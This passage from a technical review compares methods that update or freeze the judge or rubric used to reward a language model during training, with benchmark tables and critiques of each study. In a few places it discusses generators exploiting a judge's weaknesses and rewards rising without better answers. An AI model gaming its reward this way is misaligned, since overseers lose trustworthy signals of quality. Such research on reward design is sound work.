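$$\mathcal{L}_J = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(J(x, y^+) - J(x, y^-)\big)\Big],$$

where $J$ is its score and $y^+$ is the answer that counts as better. The loss resembles DPO's, but it acts on the judge's scores instead of the generator's probabilities. The judge's opinion has no influence on which answer becomes $y^+$, so the update can correct the judge where it is wrong.

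The update can also mislead the judge if the assumed ranking is wrong. To check the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in every pair, in both orders. The generator's answer beat the challenger's in 87.9% of comparisons at the first iteration, and this share gradually fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder for both. The combined answers won only 21.1% of comparisons at the first iteration and fewer than half in each of the first three, but they won more than half from the fourth iteration and later about 70% to 80%.

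One kind of pair was labeled correctly only 21.1% of the time, which is worse than chance. With equal numbers of both kinds, only about 55% of the labels in the first iteration were right, as judged by Claude. The researchers argue that the judge always has a usable signal because one kind of pair is reliable early in training and the other late. But the loss weights both kinds equally throughout, and the judge cannot tell which kind is reliable. The wrong labels probably did little harm because each update used only about 500 pairs. Leaving out the combined answers until the generator could solve the subtasks might have worked better, but the published ablations don't test this because they remove one kind of pair for the whole run.

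### What the frozen judge missed

The table compares updated and frozen judges in *J-Zero* for the 4B generator. The first column averages tests of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following, where a program can check most answers. The second averages three tests that other language models grade: AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and a creative-writing test.

| Judge | Verifiable tasks | Unverifiable tasks |
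|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| 8B, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8B, updated | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3B, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B, updated | 52.62 | 22.33 |

With the 8B judge, the frozen run kept up for three iterations with the run that trained the judge alongside the generator. It then levelled off, while the other run kept improving through all ten iterations. The frozen run finished 1.66 points lower on verifiable tasks and 4.44 points lower on unverifiable ones, but it still achieved more than four fifths of the other run's gain on verifiable tasks and about three fifths on unverifiable ones.

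The researchers explain the plateau as a ceiling on the frozen judge's ability. Once it can't distinguish between the generator's answers, its scores stop helping. The 3B results fit this explanation poorly. A smaller judge should reach its ceiling sooner, yet the generator trained with the frozen 3B judge scored 3.2 points higher on unverifiable tasks than the one trained with the frozen 8B judge. Replacing the frozen 8B judge with the frozen 3B judge recovered most of the gain from updating the 8B judge. The generator may have exploited a particular weakness in the 8B judge, or the frozen 8B run may have scored lower by chance. We can't tell which without repeated runs or a measure of each judge's accuracy on the latest answers. Each run's score also comes from its best checkpoint, which the researchers chose using the same benchmarks.

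The updated judge did get slightly better on RM-Bench, and the breakdown suggests how.

| Pairs in RM-Bench | Before the loop | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the better answer has the more elaborate style | 97.40% | −0.74 |
| Normal: both answers have a similar style | about 95.4% | +0.01 |
| Hard: the better answer has the plainer style | 85.08% | +4.77 |

The judge improved on hard pairs, got slightly worse on easy pairs and stayed the same on normal pairs, where it still had room to improve. If it had become better at recognizing good content, it should have improved on normal pairs too. The results are what one would expect if training had mainly reduced its bias toward elaborate writing. That would still help the loop, because a generator can easily learn to make a weak answer more elaborate.

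The main limit on this evidence is that the judge had already been trained on a large outside collection of preferences before the loop began. In the 4B experiments, it also has twice as many parameters as the generator. The loop itself adds no outside labels, but these experiments don't show a model learning to judge itself from scratch. The researchers leave it to later work to test a judge that shares the generator's starting weights and writes out its verdicts. The gains were also much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. It gained 1.89 points on verifiable tasks and 0.35 on unverifiable ones, and there was no run with a frozen judge for comparison.

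### Scoring criteria that change with the generator

A judge can also change without any update to the model that gives the scores. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, split judging into writing the criteria and applying them. One model, Qwen3-8B, writes both the answers and a rubric for each question, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B scores the answers against the rubric. Training alternates between 50 steps on answers and 50 steps on rubrics. A rubric $r$ earns

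$$R(r) = 0.7\,\big[s_r(x, y^+) - s_r(x, y^-)\big] + 0.3\,f(r),$$

where $s_r$ is the small judge's score under that rubric and $f(r)$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. A well-formed rubric under which the better answer scores 0.9 and the worse one 0.4 therefore earns 0.65.

The main configuration labels the generator's current answer as better than one it wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. This is reasonable while the generator improves. But if the generator has begun to exploit the rubrics, its later answers are worse, and training on these labels will produce new rubrics that reward the exploit just when the judge most needs correcting.

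Training made the rubrics more concrete, raising the share of criteria that name a specific expected value from 6.9% to 19.3%. For one geometry question, the rubric put 80% of the weight on whether the answer gave the correct maximum area, 144. The model writes the rubric from the question alone, so naming an expected value resembles Zhou's remedy of making the judge answer first, and has the same weakness. If the model works out the wrong value, right answers will fail the rubric, and a generator with the same weights is likely to make the same mistake and earn a high score for it.

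The generator trained alongside its rubric writer averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks. When Li, Xin and colleagues trained the rubric writer first and then froze it, the generator averaged 68.3% at best. The one-point advantage comes entirely from two benchmarks, HumanEval+ (86.2% against 80.2%) and AlpacaEval (42.2% against 35.1%). On the other ten combined, the generator with the frozen rubric writer scored slightly higher.

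Updating the rubrics on a fixed schedule doesn't guarantee that the scores stay informative. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of training for 1,000 steps and checked 100 prompts during the run. At first, 27% to 32% of the prompts gave no signal because all the answers to them earned the same score. By step 1,000, the share was 44%. Average performance on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8% to 61.0% in the second half of the run.

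RACE, a method published in October 2026, decides case by case which role to train. If the answers to a prompt are nearly identical, RACE skips the prompt because neither role would learn from it. If the answers differ but the scores don't, RACE attributes this to the rubric and saves the prompt for rubric training. A rubric phase begins when high, uniform scores persist across batches and ends when the rubrics stop improving.

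The labels in RACE come from the failed rubric itself. The answer that it scored highest counts as better than the one it scored lowest, and a new rubric earns

$$\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two scores and the clip keeps the reward between −1 and 1. Suppose the old rubric gave 0.81 and 0.80. A new rubric that gives 0.85 and 0.80 earns the maximum reward of 1, and one that gives 0.80 and 0.85 earns −1. The method therefore treats a difference of 0.01 as if it settled which answer is better, the overconfidence that *CREAM* identified in ordinary self-rewarding loops. If the two scores are equal, an arbitrary rule picks the winner.

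Despite these doubtful labels, the generator averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for *EvoLM*. These benchmarks exclude HumanEval+ and AlpacaEval, the two tests on which training the rubrics alongside the generator had helped most, so the comparison may slightly disadvantage *EvoLM*.

### What fixed-set accuracy predicts

The experiments with rubrics suggest that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is not a good guide to its usefulness, so researchers may have to train generators to choose between judges. The table gives results from *EvoLM*, including accuracy on RewardBench 2. In most of that test the judge must pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

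| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 | Generator's average |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 86.4% | 59.7% |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1, prompted | 36.6% | 66.7% |
| Rubrics from Qwen3-8B, prompted | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Rubric writer trained first, then frozen | 46.0% | 68.3% |
| Rubric writer trained alongside the generator | 46.0% | 69.3% |

The most accurate judge produced by far the worst generator. Li, Xin and colleagues also claim that the variant with the highest RewardBench 2 accuracy never gave the best generator in any group of ablations. Their figures support this in five of seven groups. In another, the version with separate models for answers and rubrics was more accurate and tied for the best generator. In the last, which compares different starting models, Qwen3-8B came first on both measures. The main configuration gave the best generator in four of the five supporting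 groups, so those groups are weaker evidence than they appear.

Across the 19 distinct variants trained on Qwen3-8B, the correlation between the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the generator's average score is about −0.06. The generators' average scores differ by only three points, so noise could hide a weak correlation, but a strong one would probably show.

The full version of RACE had both the highest RewardBench 2 accuracy (49.2%) and the best generator, but among the six reduced versions that Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested, the correlation between judging accuracy and generator quality is again close to zero. The most accurate of the six, at 48.7%, produced the weakest generator, at 70.8%. Small differences on such tests may also not be reproducible. When the team ran the older method, it scored 32.2% on JudgeBench, another fixed test set, whereas its developers had reported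 44.4%.

Accuracy still matters. The Skywork model that did badly here appears to be the one that *J-Zero* used, where even the frozen version raised the generator by almost eight points on verifiable tasks. The generators differed, however. One was a base model with much to learn from almost any sensible judge, while the other had already been through extensive training that a misleading reward could undo. Testing a judge on a fixed set of other models' answers does not show which of these situations it will face.

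### Would the final judge have worked from the start?

An updated judge might help only because it ends up better than the one it replaced. If so, one could use the finished judge from the first training step onward, without updating it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *EvoRS*.

The judge is a frozen Qwen3.5-27B, but its scoring rules change during training. Every five training steps, an AI agent reads recent answers and their scores and looks for weaknesses. It may revise the criteria, the scoring method (a continuous score, a checklist or deductions for specific flaws) or how several scores are combined. The system tests each proposed revision on the same answers and keeps the old rules if no proposal does better. The generator is Qwen3-4B, and three other language models grade the final results.

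| Reward rules | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.89 | 60.91 |
| Simple rubric, fixed | 56.28 | 59.91 |
| Final evolved rules, fixed from the start | 56.31 | 60.57 |
| Rules that evolve during training | 57.00 | 65.68 |

The finished rules, when used from the start, did hardly better than the simple rubric the system began with, and on role-play they left the generator slightly below its starting point. The order of changes evidently mattered, plausibly because rules written late in training address faults that appear late and are a poor guide for a generator that still makes different ones. This is the clearest support among these experiments for fitting the judge to the current generator, though it comes from changing the judge's rules, not from training its weights. The difference was also much smaller on writing (0.7 points) than on role-play (five points).

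### Shared or separate weights

When the judge and generator share weights, training the judge also changes the generator. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) reports a case from October 2026 in which this appears to have done harm.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct was trained to write short programs, with unit tests supplying the reward. Training changed only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights equal to about 1% of the model. In one arm, the same adapter was also trained on the programs the model had just written, to repair those that failed and to choose the better of two. After five iterations, this arm solved 77.07% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. The arm without the extra tasks solved 79.63%, the same as the model before training.

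The loss is about four problems out of 164, with a single run per arm, so it could easily be chance. The drift is harder to attribute to chance. The KL divergence from the starting model, the usual measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved, was about 34 times as large in the arm with the extra tasks, despite a stronger penalty on drift. The programs used in that arm's training also shrank from 185 tokens to 95, while those in the other arm stayed near 180. Batjargal and Tomuro suspect that the adapter was drifting towards the short outputs of the comparison task, whose correct response is a single letter.

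The experiment is weak evidence against shared judges in particular. The model's judgments never supplied the reward, and the comparison task had one twentieth of the weight of the repair task. The arm with the extra tasks also took more training steps, which the experiment did not control for. The experiment does show that extra tasks can change a generator substantially without improving it. The researchers propose separate adapters for the two roles on one shared model, which would use much less memory than two full models.

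In *EvoLM*, sharing weights between the generator and the rubric writer did no visible harm to the generator, which averaged 69.3% with shared or separate weights. Separate weights did make the rubric writer 2.4 points more accurate on RewardBench 2. The two roles are more alike in that setup, since both write ordinary text and learn through the same kind of reinforcement learning. Equal averages don't rule out subtler harm, such as the bias that *RECURSE* found spreading from one role to the other through shared weights. Separate weights, as in *J-Zero*, at least guarantee that learning to judge can't disturb the generator.

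### Labels from people and checkable tasks

The labels so far all rest on an assumption about which answers are better. *Verifine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), also from October, uses human judgments instead, but only when training stalls. It trains a model that watches driving video, reasons about the scene in words and plans a path. The judge scores the reasoning on a rubric that covers safety, attention to the relevant parts of the scene and whether the plan follows from them. Claude Opus 5 applies the rubric, and a 2-billion-parameter model learns to imitate it so that scoring is fast enough for training.

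To decide when to call in the experts, the system watches a fixed set of 2,134 scenes with human-checked annotations. It compares the change in the judge's reward, $\Delta R$, with the change in performance on this set, $\Delta P$:

$$G = |\Delta R - \Delta P|.$$

A large $G$ means that approval and quality have begun to diverge. When $G$ is large or progress has stopped, the system requests human scores for a selection of uncertain or important cases, and an agent revises the rubric to match them. Where the judge and the experts still disagree, the experts can correct the rubric or change their own scores. Changing their scores could raise agreement merely because the experts have adopted the judge's view, so the researchers measure agreement on separate cases whose labels never change.

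The first version of the small judge had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on the early test cases, but only 0.07 on challenging cases collected later from a more advanced generator. After one revision, the judge's correlation on those later cases was 0.74. This is rare direct evidence of an unchanged judge failing on a newer generator's answers. The drop to 0.07 exaggerates the overall decline, because the system looks for cases where the judge is unsure or inconsistent.

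The generator improved with each revision. Its reasoning score rose from 60.6 before training to 67.3 with the first judge, 70.6 with the second and 71.6 with the third, as measured by a fixed evaluator that compares answers with human annotations. Zhou, Luo and colleagues trained the generator afresh from the same starting point each time, with the same number of steps, so the later gains can't come from longer training. They could come from the judge or the choice of training scenes, which changed together. The human effort was modest, at 612 scored scenarios over two rounds of revision.

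DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) also begins with human labels but later replaces them with labels produced by extra computation. Experts scored an initial set of mathematical proofs, and a verifier learned to list the flaws in a proof and predict its score. Such a verifier can predict the right score while inventing flaws, so a second check rewards it only for real ones. As the generator's proofs became harder to grade, the system verified each new proof many times, checked the reported flaws, and turned the results into labels for the next verifier. These labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds. Repeated checks can catch an error that a single one would miss, so the labels can be better than the verifier's usual judgments. But they can still contain errors that the verifier and its checker both make every time.

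The *Kimi K2* technical report (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes a model that uses a set of rubrics to compare its own answers to open-ended prompts. Throughout training, its critic also keeps learning from new answers to prompts whose results a program can check. These checks provide reliable labels for the current generator's answers without human annotators. But they don't cover the open-ended answers the critic also judges, and a critic that gets better at spotting wrong sums won't necessarily get better at telling a moving story from a sentimental one.

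### The case for freezing

If the judge is frozen, the reward can rise only because the answers have changed. If the judge is updated, the reward may rise because the answers are better or because the judge now scores the same answers higher, as happened in Meta-Rewarding. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives stability as one reason for holding the scorer fixed. Its model translates between molecules and descriptions of them, and a copy of the model scores each translation by how well the copy could recover the original from it. The copy stays frozen during each round of training, then takes on the model's improved weights before the next.

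Freezing the judge also makes it possible to identify what caused an improvement. Li, Xin and colleagues kept their 1.7B judge fixed so that any improvement in the reward had to come from the rubrics. In a fully shared loop, everything changes at once, so nobody can isolate the cause afterwards. A frozen judge also takes less compute, and a check of its accuracy or calibration on a given set of answers still holds after the next update.

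In practice, the judges in these experiments are frozen for most of the training. The experiments differ in how long the generator trains before its judge changes.

| Experiment | What changes | Generator steps between changes |
|---|---|---|
| *EvoRS* | Criteria and scoring rules | 5 |
| *J-Zero* | The judge's weights | 15 |
| RACE | The rubric writer | About 21 to 27 on average |
| *EvoLM* | The rubric writer | 50 |
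| *Verifine* | The rubric and the small judge | 2,700 |

Only *EvoLM* varied how often training switches between the judge and the generator while keeping the rest of the method fixed. The generator averaged 67.9% when they switched every 2 steps, 68.5% at 10, 68.6% at 20, 69.3% at 50 and 68.7% at 100. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they don't support updating the judge as often as possible.

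For a weaker model, a good frozen judge can beat one that it develops itself. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.8% when it trained its own rubric writer under the full *EvoLM* procedure. It averaged 46.9% when it learned from the frozen final rubric writer of the Qwen3-8B run, and 45.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1, which had no rubric training. The frozen rubric writers came from stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, but here the judge's initial quality mattered more than its ability to adapt.
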